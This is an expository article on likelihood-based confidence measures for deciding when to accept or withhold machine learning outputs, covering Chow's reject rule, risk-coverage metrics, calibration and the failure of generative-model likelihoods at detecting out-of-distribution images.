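# Likelihood-based confidence measures for deciding when to trust machine learning outputs

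## Accepting or withholding a model's output

A likelihood-based confidence measure is a number, derived from a machine learning model's own likelihoods, that helps people decide whether to rely on a particular output. A likelihood is the probability or density that a trained model assigns to an input or an output, such as the label it picked for an image or the sentence it wrote in reply to a question. Engineers compare the confidence measure with a threshold. If it clears the threshold, the system uses the output. Otherwise, the system abstains, which means it withholds the output and either leaves the case unanswered or passes it to a person or another system.

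The option to withhold an output dates back at least to 1957, when C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, was working on machines that read magnetic-ink numerals on checks and other business documents. Worn print and electrical noise made some characters ambiguous, so Chow's design had one output channel for each character and one more for leaving the character unidentified. Ashok Agrawala reprinted Chow's 1957 paper and its 1970 sequel in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Current work on neural networks and language models still uses the decision rule in these papers.

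### The predictor and the gate

Selective prediction is prediction with an option to abstain, and it is called selective classification when the outputs are class labels. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, define a selective classifier as a classifier paired with a confidence score. The classifier maps an input to a label, and the confidence score maps the same input to a number that is higher when the label is more likely to be correct. The system outputs the label if the score reaches a fixed threshold and abstains otherwise. The score and the threshold together form the selector, or gate.

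The gates that accept or withhold a model's output differ in the information they use. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes separate gates, which use only the input. They can be placed in front of any predictor, which then doesn't have to run on the cases they stop. A dependent gate uses a score from the predictor's output, typically the probability of the chosen label. Developers can also train a single model with abstention as one of its outputs, though this usually means designing a new training algorithm. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) distinguishes simply rejecting a case after an abstention from passing it to another model or a human expert.

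Coverage and selective risk describe how a gate performs. Coverage is the share of cases for which the system gives an output, and selective risk is the error rate among those outputs. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) writes selective risk as the average loss over all cases, with withheld outputs counted as zero, divided by the coverage. The loss is usually 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. A system that answers four questions out of a thousand and gets one of the four wrong therefore has a selective risk of 25 percent. Either measure is easy to improve alone, because a system can reach full coverage by answering everything and may get a risk near zero by answering almost nothing.

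### Ten predictions

Suppose we sort a classifier's ten predictions by confidence, highest first. The predictions ranked 6, 9 and 10 are wrong, and the other seven are correct. Lowering the threshold step by step releases the predictions in order, and the risk changes as follows.

| Last prediction released | Correct? | Coverage | Selective risk | Risk under a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
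| Ranks 1 to 5 | yes | up to 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Rank 6 | no | 60% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Rank 7 | yes | 70% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Rank 8 | yes | 80% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Rank 9 | no | 90% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Rank 10 | no | 100% | 30% | 30% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. At full coverage, the risk always equals the predictor's ordinary error rate, which is 30 percent in this case. The curve is not monotonic. Tightening the gate from 80 to 60 percent coverage raises the risk because the two predictions it removes are both correct. This happens in real systems too. Cattelan and Silva plot the curves of several image classifiers, including EfficientNet-V2-XL, whose risk does not drop below 5 percent at any coverage when the score is its highest label probability. A second model reaches a 2 percent error rate while still answering 61.9 percent of cases.

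The last column shows the best any score could do with these ten predictions. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, state that a perfect ranking makes no errors until coverage equals the predictor's overall accuracy. Beyond that point, its accuracy on released outputs is the overall accuracy divided by the coverage. A perfect ranking of these predictions would therefore reach 70 percent coverage without an error. The actual ranking reaches only 50 percent because of one badly placed error. The bound is optimistic because it assumes that a score could identify every error in advance, which is impossible if the same input sometimes has one label and sometimes another.

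To compare many gates, researchers use the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. On a finite test set, *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) computes it as the average of the selective risks at each step of coverage, which is also the expected risk at a randomly chosen coverage. The AURC is 0.096 for the ten predictions and would be 0.065 under a perfect ranking. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, notes that a score that orders predictions arbitrarily has, on average, the same risk at every coverage, namely the overall error rate. An arbitrary ranking of the ten predictions would therefore have an average AURC of 0.30.

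The raw area is hard to interpret across models. Cattelan and Silva point out that an AURC of 0.05 could belong to an ideal score on a weak classifier or to a useless score on a classifier that is wrong 5 percent of the time. Subtracting the ideal area gives the excess AURC, 0.031 in the example, but this still depends heavily on the classifier's accuracy. Their normalised version divides the excess by the distance between arbitrary and ideal:

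normalised AURC = (AURC − ideal AURC) / (overall error rate − ideal AURC)

A perfect ranking scores 0 and an arbitrary one scores 1. The ranking of the ten predictions scores (0.096 − 0.065) / (0.30 − 0.065), or about 0.13, which is fairly good.

Even the normalised figure is heavily affected by a single confident error. If the error at rank 6 moves to rank 1 and the others stay where they are, the risk is 100 percent at the first step, 50 percent at the second and 33 percent at the third. The AURC rises to 0.324, worse than arbitrary order, although the correct prediction still ranks higher in 14 of the 21 pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticises this weight on confident errors and proposes a different area, which divides the released errors by all cases instead of by the released ones.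 On that measure the altered list is better than arbitrary order, scoring 0.115 against 0.15.

Which measure is fairer depends on how people will use the gate. Someone who plans to accept only the top tenth of outputs should care a great deal about an error at rank 1. Any area under a curve also averages over settings that nobody will use, and when two curves cross, each gate is better at some settings. Fixing a tolerable risk and reporting the coverage is often more informative. The original list allows 50 percent coverage at a risk limit of 10 percent and 80 percent coverage at a limit of 15 percent.

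### Chow's rule

The curve lists the options but does not choose among them. For that one needs to know how bad an error is compared with an abstention. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use a convenient set of payoffs in a study of factual question answering. Take a number τ between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong answer earns −τ, and an abstention earns 0. If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected payoff of giving it is

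p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ.

Abstaining scores 0, so answering has a positive expected score exactly when p, the probability that the answer is correct, exceeds τ. This is Chow's rule. At τ = 0.85, a correct answer scores 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85, so it takes almost six correct answers to make up for one mistake.

The scores above can be rescaled or shifted without changing which action is best. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) suggests telling a language model that a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a mistake scores −τ/(1 − τ), which divides each score above by 1 − τ. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tests a wording in which a correct answer scores 1, an abstention τ and a mistake 0, which adds τ to each score above.

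Chow worked with costs instead of payoffs. The machine should reject whenever the probability of the most likely class is below 1 minus a ratio, which is how much more a rejection costs than a correct answer, divided by how much more an error costs than a correct answer. If a wrong diagnosis costs twenty times as much as a manual review, and a correct diagnosis costs nothing, the ratio is 1/20 and the threshold is 0.95. This threshold applies when all mistakes cost the same. Chow's 1957 paper also allows different costs for different mistakes, since misreading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than misreading it as a nine.

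Terven and colleagues connect the payoffs to the curve by expressing the average payoff per case as coverage × (1 − selective risk − τ). A gate therefore does better than withholding every answer only if more than a fraction τ of the answers it releases are right. In the ten-prediction example with τ = 0.5, releasing eight predictions is best, with an average payoff of 0.30, compared with 0.20 for releasing all ten. With τ = 0.75, releasing five is best, with an average payoff of 0.125, and releasing all ten is worse than releasing none.

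The 1970 paper shows that because every released output has an error probability below 1 − τ, the selective risk is also below 1 − τ. It follows too that as τ rises, avoiding each additional error means withholding more correct answers. With τ = 0.9, outputs just below the threshold are correct about nine times in ten, so withholding ten of them gives up nine correct answers to avoid one mistake. The paper also shows that the error rate can be calculated without checking any answers, by averaging the error probabilities of the released outputs. Chow saw this as a practical advantage because finding recognition errors took human inspection, whereas the machine could count its own rejections.

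All of this assumes that p is the true probability of being correct, but a trained model provides only an estimate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when these estimates are inaccurate, Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best tradeoff between errors and rejections. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class, which did better on remote-sensing images that combine data from several sensors. The label-free error estimate is even more sensitive to inaccurate probabilities. For example, a model that assigns 0.99 to every output would have an estimated error rate of 1 percent regardless of its actual accuracy.

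Moon tested whether language models can apply the threshold themselves when the prompt states the rule, using twelve training checkpoints of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At τ = 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. With that line included, raising τ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points, so the models responded to the wording and hardly at all to the threshold. Without the line, some checkpoints made inconsistent decisions on as many as 40 percent of the questions, such as declining at a low threshold and then answering at a higher one. A gate outside the model avoids this inconsistency because, with the answers and scores held fixed, raising the threshold never releases an answer that was already withheld.

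### Ranking and calibration

A score can be good in two ways that are easy to confuse. Ranking is how well it places correct outputs above incorrect ones, whatever its numerical values. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy, so that answers given 80 percent are right 80 percent of the time. Take two scores for the same ten predictions, seven of them correct:

- Score A gives all ten predictions 0.70. It is perfectly calibrated and ranks nothing.
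- Score B gives the seven correct ones 0.52 and the three wrong ones 0.51. It ranks perfectly and is badly calibrated.

With A, a gate can only release everything or nothing. With B, a threshold of 0.515 releases all seven correct predictions and no errors, but applying Chow's rule to B's raw scores with τ = 0.75 would withhold all ten predictions. The risk-coverage curve depends only on how the scores rank the predictions. Calibration matters when people use the score as the p in Chow's rule.

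A common measure of ranking is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The original ten predictions have 19 of 21 such pairs in the right order, for an AUROC of about 0.90. Rescaling the scores without changing their order affects neither the AUROC nor the risk-coverage curve. Rabanser and Papernot argue that the common practice of adjusting a model's confidence values with an order-preserving correction rarely improves a selective classifier, since it rarely changes how the outputs are ranked. Cattelan and Silva go further and treat correcting confidence values and improving selective classification as distinct problems, where optimising one may harm the other.

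The separation is less clear when scores from several models are merged. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) keeps the most confident share of predictions and defers the rest. It evaluates five versions of the classifier, each with its own rescaling of the probabilities, and warns that the AURC of the merged predictions can differ appreciably from the average of the five individual AURCs. A score of 0.9 from one version may not mean the same as 0.9 from another, so the merged ranking can be worse even when each version ranks its own predictions well.

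### Familiar, probable, correct

So far the score has been an arbitrary number. In practice, likelihood scores measure different things, and it helps to separate three questions: whether the input is familiar, meaning it resembles the training data; whether the output is probable under the model; and whether the output is correct. The user of a gate usually wants to know whether the output is correct, but a trained model's likelihoods directly measure only the first two.

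The familiarity of an input, the probability of the model's output and the correctness of that output often don't match. A classifier that learned to recognise cats from photographs may well be right when it labels a painting "cat", even though the input is unfamiliar. A badly worn numeral that could be a four or a nine is a familiar sort of input to a model that reads bank checks, but neither label is very probable. A language model can also give a highly probable but wrong answer to an ordinary question. Terven and colleagues mention the benchmark TruthfulQA, on which models repeat common human misconceptions. A misconception that appears often in the training text will tend to get a high likelihood.

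Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons to withhold a model's output, and a check designed for one will miss cases of the other. Novelty rejection applies to inputs too different from the training examples. Ambiguity rejection applies when the model cannot recover the right relation between input and output, either because the classes overlap or because the model is too simple to separate them.

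Researchers also mix up these questions. An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source than the training data, and researchers have proposed many methods for detecting such inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that popular methods actually test whether the input produces unusual internal features or an unconfident prediction. When the result of that test doesn't match whether the input came from another source, the methods make errors that no tuning removes. Even a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs would be a poor way to decide which outputs to accept if the classifier handled many of those inputs well. A score aimed at correctness would compare how common such an input is among the model's successes and among its failures. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, show that this likelihood ratio is the optimal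 score.

### Densities and the models that supply them

When the possible outcomes form a list, such as ten digits or the words in a vocabulary, a model can give each one a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. For a continuous quantity, the probability of any exact value, such as a length of exactly 0.3 metres, is zero. A model of continuous data therefore assigns a density, which is probability per unit of volume (or per unit of length, when there is only one quantity). Multiplying the density by a volume gives a probability.

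A probability density can exceed 1, and its value depends on the units. If a length is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5 metres, its density is 2 per metre, or 0.02 per centimetre. Changing units rescales every density by the same factor, but other changes of description can rescale some densities more than others. For example, if a number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, then 0.1 and 0.9 have equal density. If we record the number's square instead, the same two cases become 0.01 and 0.81, with densities of 5 and about 0.56, so the first looks nine times as typical as the second. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) uses this fact to argue that methods that flag inputs by their density can give different results under different descriptions of the same data, even if the model has learned the density exactly. The probabilities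 of labels and words do not have this problem.

The type of model determines which likelihoods are available. A generative model describes how the data arise. A full generative model covers inputs and labels jointly, so it can be used to calculate both how likely an input is and how likely each label is given that input. Some generative models cover only the inputs. A discriminative model, such as logistic regression or a standard neural network classifier, learns only the probabilities of the labels given the input. Hendrickx and colleagues conclude that a full generative model supports both novelty and ambiguity rejection, a model of the inputs alone supports novelty rejection, and a discriminative model supports ambiguity rejection.

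Chow's 1970 paper gives an example with two equally common classes and a single measurement. For class 1, the measurement is spread evenly from 0 to 1, with density 1. For class 2, it is spread evenly from 0.5 to 2.5, with density 0.5. The ranges overlap between 0.5 and 1, where the probability of class 1 is 1 / (1 + 0.5), or two thirds, because the classes are equally common. Three eighths of all measurements fall in this overlap. A system that always answers "class 1" there is wrong on one eighth of all cases. With τ above two thirds, it abstains on the whole overlap and makes no errors, but it also withholds correct answers on a quarter of all cases.

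Suppose the input is a measurement of 40, perhaps from a broken sensor. Both densities are zero, so the generative model flags the input as unlike either class. A logistic regression fitted to the same two classes would assign class 2 a probability close to 1, because it captures only that larger measurements favour class 2.

Despite this advantage, generative models are much harder to learn. Hendrickx and colleagues note that a joint model must capture the relations among all the features of the input, which requires either enormous training sets or strong assumptions. Training also fits the model to the whole range of possible inputs, although telling the classes apart requires accuracy only near the boundary between them.

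## Judging whether an input is familiar from its likelihood

In 1994 Christopher Bishop suggested pairing a neural network with a second model that estimates the density of the training inputs, and discarding the network's prediction wherever that density is low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) explain in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that the network was probably trained on too few examples in such a region to make a reliable decision there. A common way to set the threshold is to accept only inputs in the densest region that holds, say, 95 percent of ordinary inputs. This method needs no labels and no examples of unusual inputs.

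Judging familiarity by likelihood requires a model that can assign a probability density to inputs as complex as photographs. Deep generative models can do this, but they often assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones, so a likelihood threshold favors the wrong images.

### How generative models compute a likelihood

Here p(x) denotes the probability or density of an input x. Most models work with its logarithm, log p(x), because the probability of a whole image is too small for a computer to handle directly.

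An autoregressive model puts the numbers that make up an input in a fixed order and predicts each one from those before it. Adding up the logarithms of the predictions gives

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_D | x₁, …, x_{D−1}),

where D is how many numbers there are. PixelCNN does this for images, pixel by pixel. If each prediction is a distribution over the 256 possible values of a pixel, the result is a true probability.

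A normalizing flow is an invertible function f that turns an input into an equally long list of numbers z, called the latent representation. Training shapes f so that the training data, once transformed, look like draws from a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of the input:

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The first term is the log density of the latent representation. The second, the volume term, measures how much f stretches the space around x. For example, a flow on a single number might use f(x) = 2x. The standard Gaussian has density 0.40 at zero. Since f doubles the distance between points, the original points were twice as dense, and the density at x = 0 is 0.80. Glow, a 2018 flow for images, stacks many simple steps whose volume terms take little computation. A typical step leaves half of the numbers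 unchanged and feeds them to a neural network, which computes how to scale and shift the other half.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) also has latent variables, but it generates x from z with some randomness. Computing p(x) exactly would mean averaging over every z that might have produced the input, which is too expensive. A second network therefore proposes a distribution q(z | x) of plausible latent values, and this yields a lower bound:

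log p(x) ≥ average of log p(x | z) over q − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal. A VAE gives a lower bound on an input's likelihood, so a low value can mean that the input is improbable or only that the bound is loose.

Diffusion models learn to remove noise from data, and in doing so they estimate the gradient of log p(x), which gives the direction in which the log density rises fastest and how steeply it rises. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that the gradient fixes the density up to a constant, because the changes can be added up along a path from a reference point. To compute the density in practice, as Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) explain in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, researchers usually run the model as a flow that gradually turns an image into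 noise, and track how much the flow expands or contracts space. This requires second derivatives, which take roughly twice as much computation as the gradient. Diffusion models also provide a lower bound on log p(x), as VAEs do. A related method, flow matching, trains a continuous flow of this kind directly.

To compare images of different sizes, researchers report bits per dimension:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D.

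Lower values in bits per dimension mean higher likelihood. The unit comes from data compression, where a code built from the model needs about −log₂ p(x) bits to store x (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021, *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*). An ordinary uncompressed image takes 8 bits per dimension. Flows output densities instead of probabilities, so researchers add a little noise to the pixel values during training so that the density approximates the probability of a pixel value.

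### The house-number result

Nalisnick and colleagues trained a small version of Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and measured the likelihood it assigned to photographs of house numbers from SVHN. They also trained a model on FashionMNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, and measured the likelihood it assigned to handwritten digits from MNIST.

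| Training set | Its training images | Its test images | Images from the other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

All values are average bits per dimension, where lower means more likely, so in both experiments the model gave the unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than the images it had trained on. The difference between CIFAR-10's test images and the house numbers is 1.075 bits per dimension. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. This difference in average log density corresponds to a density ratio of about 2^3,300, or roughly 10^994, in favour of the house numbers.

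Histograms showed that the whole distribution of house-number images was shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few odd images did not cause the result. PixelCNN and a VAE showed the same pattern on both pairs of datasets. Averaging five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. Stopping training early would not have helped, because the house numbers had higher likelihood throughout training. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

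The effect does not occur in reverse when a Glow model is trained on house numbers, as it does not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers. Any explanation has to account for this asymmetry, and for why a model trained on CIFAR-10 doesn't generate house numbers even though it gives them a high likelihood.

Newer models still have this problem. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) trained flow-matching models and computed the AUROC of the likelihood, which here is the chance that a familiar image gets a higher likelihood than an unfamiliar one. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, the AUROC was 0.105 against house numbers and 0.496 against CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. With house numbers as the familiar set, it was 0.980 against CIFAR-10. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* also reports a catastrophic failure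 for the likelihood of a Diffusion Transformer.

With an AUROC of 0.105, Bishop's gate would accept at least 89 percent of the house numbers it is meant to reject if its threshold let through 95 percent of CIFAR-10 images. Every house number below that threshold would rank below at least 95 percent of the CIFAR-10 images, so no more than about 11 percent of house numbers (0.105 / 0.95) can be there.

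### Data with less variance

Nalisnick and colleagues first looked at the two terms of the flow formula separately. The latent representations of house numbers had slightly lower density than those of CIFAR-10, as expected from Bishop's reasoning. The volume term was much higher for house numbers, enough to outweigh this difference.

That made the volume term the obvious suspect, so the researchers trained a version of Glow in which it is the same for every input. House numbers still came out ahead. This constant-volume model is simple enough to analyse, though only approximately. If two datasets have the same mean, the difference in their average log-likelihoods depends on how sharply the log density curves around that mean and on how widely each dataset spreads. With a Gaussian latent distribution of variance σ², the calculation gives

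average log p(SVHN) − average log p(CIFAR-10) ≈ −(1 / 2σ²) × Σ α_c² (V_c(SVHN) − V_c(CIFAR-10)).

The sum runs over the three colour channels, V_c is the variance of the pixel values in channel c, added up over the image, and α_c depends on the learned weights. The variances are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for house numbers and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Because α_c² is never negative and house numbers vary less in every channel, the formula predicts a higher likelihood for them whatever weights the model has learned.

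The same effect occurs with one-dimensional data. If a standard Gaussian model describes its data perfectly, those data have an average log density of −1.42 in natural logarithms. Data with the same mean and half the standard deviation average −1.04 under the same model because they stay closer to the peak. In this sense, house numbers lie inside the spread of CIFAR-10. In the reverse case, a model fitted to the narrower data gives the wider data a lower average log density than its own, because more of the wider data fall far from the peak.

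According to the analysis, pulling all pixel values towards middle grey should also raise the likelihood, because it reduces their variance. The researchers tested this, and the likelihood rose for both datasets. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) provides further support by showing that the failure does not require a deep generative model. The likelihood from an ordinary multivariate Gaussian fitted to CIFAR-10 pixels had an AUROC of 0.02 against house numbers.

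The formula is accurate only near the shared mean, and it does not cover ordinary Glow, whose volume term varies. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2019) points out that the formula also treats the model as a single Gaussian peak, whereas many datasets form clusters, such as the shirts, shoes and bags in FashionMNIST.

Another proposed cause of high likelihoods on unfamiliar inputs is that a flow that must map clustered data to a single Gaussian peak will leave high density in the gaps between clusters. In a two-dimensional test with two clusters, such a flow gave points in the gap an average log-likelihood of −4.87, close to the −3.25 for real data. Using a latent distribution with two peaks lowered the value in the gap to −40.11. But clustering can't be the whole cause, because models with a single latent peak still gave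 MNIST digits a high likelihood after training on only one kind of clothing.

### Density is not probability

A second explanation is that a region can have high density but hold almost no probability. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the origin, yet nearly all samples lie in a thin shell at a distance of about √3,072, or 55, from it. The log density at the origin exceeds that of a typical sample by about 3,072 / 2 = 1,536 nats, or 2,200 bits. Samples almost never fall near the origin because the region around it has so little volume. A ball with half the shell's radius has only 1/2³⁰⁷² of the volume enclosed by the shell.

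The shell is an example of a typical set, a region that contains nearly all samples and in which the log density is close to its average. On this account, an input can be suspicious because its density is too high. Diffusion models show a similar pattern. Karczewski and colleagues built a sampler that searches for images with high density under the model, and applied it to a CIFAR-10 model. At each noise level they tried, it found an image with higher density than any of the 512 ordinary samples they compared it with. These high-density images were blurry and had little detail.

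Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the direction of the effect with a standard identity. If data come from a source Q and the model's distribution is P, then

average log p(x) = −KL(Q ‖ P) − H(Q).

The first term penalizes the mismatch between the source and the model. H(Q), the entropy of the source, measures how varied and unpredictable its data are. A simple source has low entropy, which can raise its likelihood by more than the mismatch lowers it.

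The published numbers for Glow allow a rough estimate of the two effects. A Glow model trained on house numbers scored them at 2.057 bits per dimension, so their entropy can't be much higher than that. The model trained on CIFAR-10 scored them at 2.389. The mismatch therefore adds at least 0.33 bits per dimension, or about 1,000 bits per image. The likelihood does include a large penalty for unfamiliarity, but house numbers are so much simpler than CIFAR-10 images that the CIFAR-10 model still gives them a log-likelihood 3,300 bits higher per image.

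The same problem occurs with discrete outcomes, so it does not depend on densities. Suppose a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time and a model assigns exactly that probability to heads. A typical sequence of 100 flips has about ten tails, and any particular sequence with ten tails has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. A sequence of 100 heads has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is over three billion times higher. Even with this perfect model, a faulty machine that only ever reports heads would pass any test that flags low likelihood.

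There is a serious objection to applying this to images. A fair-coin model allows a run of 100 heads, but nobody expects a collection of object photographs to contain house numbers. Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath argued in 2021 that if the two sources of images do not overlap, a perfect model would give house numbers zero density, so a high likelihood for them would be evidence that the model is wrong. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept this, noting that without overlap the mismatch term for a perfect model would be infinite. Nobody observes an infinite term, so poor fit may well be part of the problem.

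### Edges and textures

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that normalizing flows learn correlations between nearby pixels and general ways of transforming images that are not specific to the training set. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours in almost any photograph, so a model that relies on this will assign high likelihood to images of any subject, and the highest to smooth ones. Robin Schirrmeister and colleagues similarly argued in 2020 that low-level features common to all images dominate the likelihood.

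Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh tested this with a local model, which predicts each pixel only from pixels at most three rows or columns away. They trained it and a full PixelCNN on CIFAR-10 and compared the two. The local model's samples have plausible textures but no recognisable objects.

| Test images | Full model | Local model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |

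Using the whole image improves the likelihood on CIFAR-10 by 0.13 bits per dimension, or about 400 bits per image. The full model's gap between CIFAR-10 and house numbers is 0.99 bits per dimension, or about 3,000 bits per image. So what the full model learns about the overall layout of horses and trucks affects the likelihood much less than the difference in low-level detail does. The layout is also the only thing it learns that is specific to CIFAR-10, since using the whole image doesn't improve the likelihood on house numbers at all.

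Karczewski and colleagues found that blurring images of faces, which removes fine detail, always raised their likelihood under a diffusion model, and that stronger blur raised it more. They also compared likelihood with the size of the image file after PNG compression, a simple measure of how much information an image contains. Simpler images, those with smaller files, tended to have higher likelihood, with a correlation of 97 percent. The images in this comparison had seven levels of blur, some extreme, which probably makes the correlation higher than it would be among ordinary photographs.

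*Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences* (2026) reports an exception, a model of ImageNet pictures that gives sharper images higher likelihood than blurrier ones. This evidence comes from inspecting the test images with the highest and lowest densities, which is a weaker test than blurring the same image step by step. Still, it suggests that whether smoother images get higher likelihood may depend on the model and its training.

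### Thin regions

In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) propose an explanation for how a model can put high density on images that it never generates. Their explanation involves intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which data can vary locally. A sheet of paper in a room has intrinsic dimension two, and a thread has one. They argue that simple images have lower intrinsic dimension, as the thread does.

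They illustrate this with a model in three dimensions that mixes two Gaussians, far apart from each other:

- The common component has weight 1 − δ. Its standard deviations are σ, σ and ε, so for small ε it looks like a sheet.
- The rare component has weight δ. Its standard deviations are ε, σ and ε, so it looks like a thread.

The peak density of each component is proportional to its weight divided by the product of its standard deviations, which is about 1 / (σ²ε) for the sheet and δ / (σε²) for the thread. The thread's peak density is therefore about δσ / ε times the sheet's, so it is higher whenever ε is smaller than δσ.

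Let σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁸. Only one sample in a million comes from the thread, but the thread has just 10⁻⁸ times the volume of the sheet. Since density is probability divided by volume, the thread's density is 10⁻⁶ / 10⁻⁸ = 100 times that of the sheet. A few thousand samples would almost certainly include none from the thread, yet a gate with a density threshold would treat points on it as the most familiar of all.

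Training does little to prevent this. Moving one millionth of the probability to the thread lowers the average log-likelihood of the training data by about one millionth, in natural logarithms. A model can therefore be nearly perfect by the measure used in training and still be badly wrong about density in a thin region. The effect arises in regions with fewer dimensions than the training data, because a region with more dimensions has a lot of volume. High density there would add up to a lot of probability, and the model would start generating images from that region.

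The example shows that such a peak is possible, but not why one should appear at the images of house numbers. Kamkari and colleagues take their explanation from Kirichenko and Schirrmeister. If a model's architecture favours certain local patterns, the model will assign high density to images made of those patterns, whether or not they were in the training data.

### Changing the coordinates

Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh make a more basic argument in *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection*. The squared-number example in the previous section showed that recording the same data differently can change which inputs look typical. Classification does not have this weakness because, given unlimited data, the best classifier assigns the same label under any reversible recoding. Le Lan and Dinh argue that anomaly detection should meet the same standard, since whether an input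 is anomalous should depend on the thing it describes.

A suitable recoding of the inputs can change their densities so that they rank in any order. Suppose the time x in minutes between two calls to a help desk has density e⁻ˣ. A gap of 0.1 minutes then has density 0.90 and a gap of 3 minutes has density 0.05, so the short gap looks 18 times as typical.

If we instead record u = 1 − e⁻ˣ, the share of gaps shorter than x, every value of u between 0 and 1 has density 1, so the two gaps look equally typical. If we record z = (1 − e⁻²ˣ) / 2, the density of z is the old density divided by the rate at which z changes with x, which is e⁻ˣ / e⁻²ˣ = eˣ. The short gap then has density 1.1 and the long one 20, so the long gap looks 18 times as typical. The calls are the same in all three cases, neither recoding loses information, and all three densities are exact.

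Le Lan and Dinh prove that in two or more dimensions, a recoding can swap the densities of any two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Turning the data into a standard Gaussian, as a flow does, therefore doesn't by itself make the densities meaningful.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that nobody designs pixel values to mislead a density model. Their proof rules out a guarantee, but it does not establish that the choice of coordinates caused the house-number result. PixelCNN fails in the same way even though it assigns probabilities to discrete pixel values, to which the change-of-variables argument doesn't directly apply. Le Lan and Dinh note that the choice of categories, such as how finely one divides colours, creates a discrete version of the problem. Their most useful observation is that recoding multiplies all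 densities at a point by the same factor, so the ratio of two densities at that point stays the same. Bishop's rule is a ratio of this kind, in which the second density is uniform over the chosen coordinates.

### Which explanations fit together

Most of these accounts explain different things and can be true together. The variance formula, the typical set and entropy all describe how simple data can receive high likelihood under a model of more varied data. Intrinsic dimension explains how the density can be high for data the model never generates. Local pixel correlations explain why the model assigns the extra density to real photographs of other subjects.

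The main disagreement is whether a better model would solve the problem. The table shows what each explanation implies about this and what fix it suggests.

| Explanation | Could a perfect model still fail? | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Lower variance | yes | adjust for the spread of the input |
| Typical set | yes | also reject inputs whose likelihood is unusually high |
| Entropy | yes, if the sources overlap | subtract an estimate of the input's complexity |
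| One latent peak for clustered data | no | use a latent distribution with several peaks |
| Local pixel correlations | no, if the sources do not overlap | change the architecture, or divide by a model of local detail |
| Low intrinsic dimension | no, since the extra density is an error | estimate the local dimension as well as the density |
| Choice of coordinates | yes | compare two densities for the same input |

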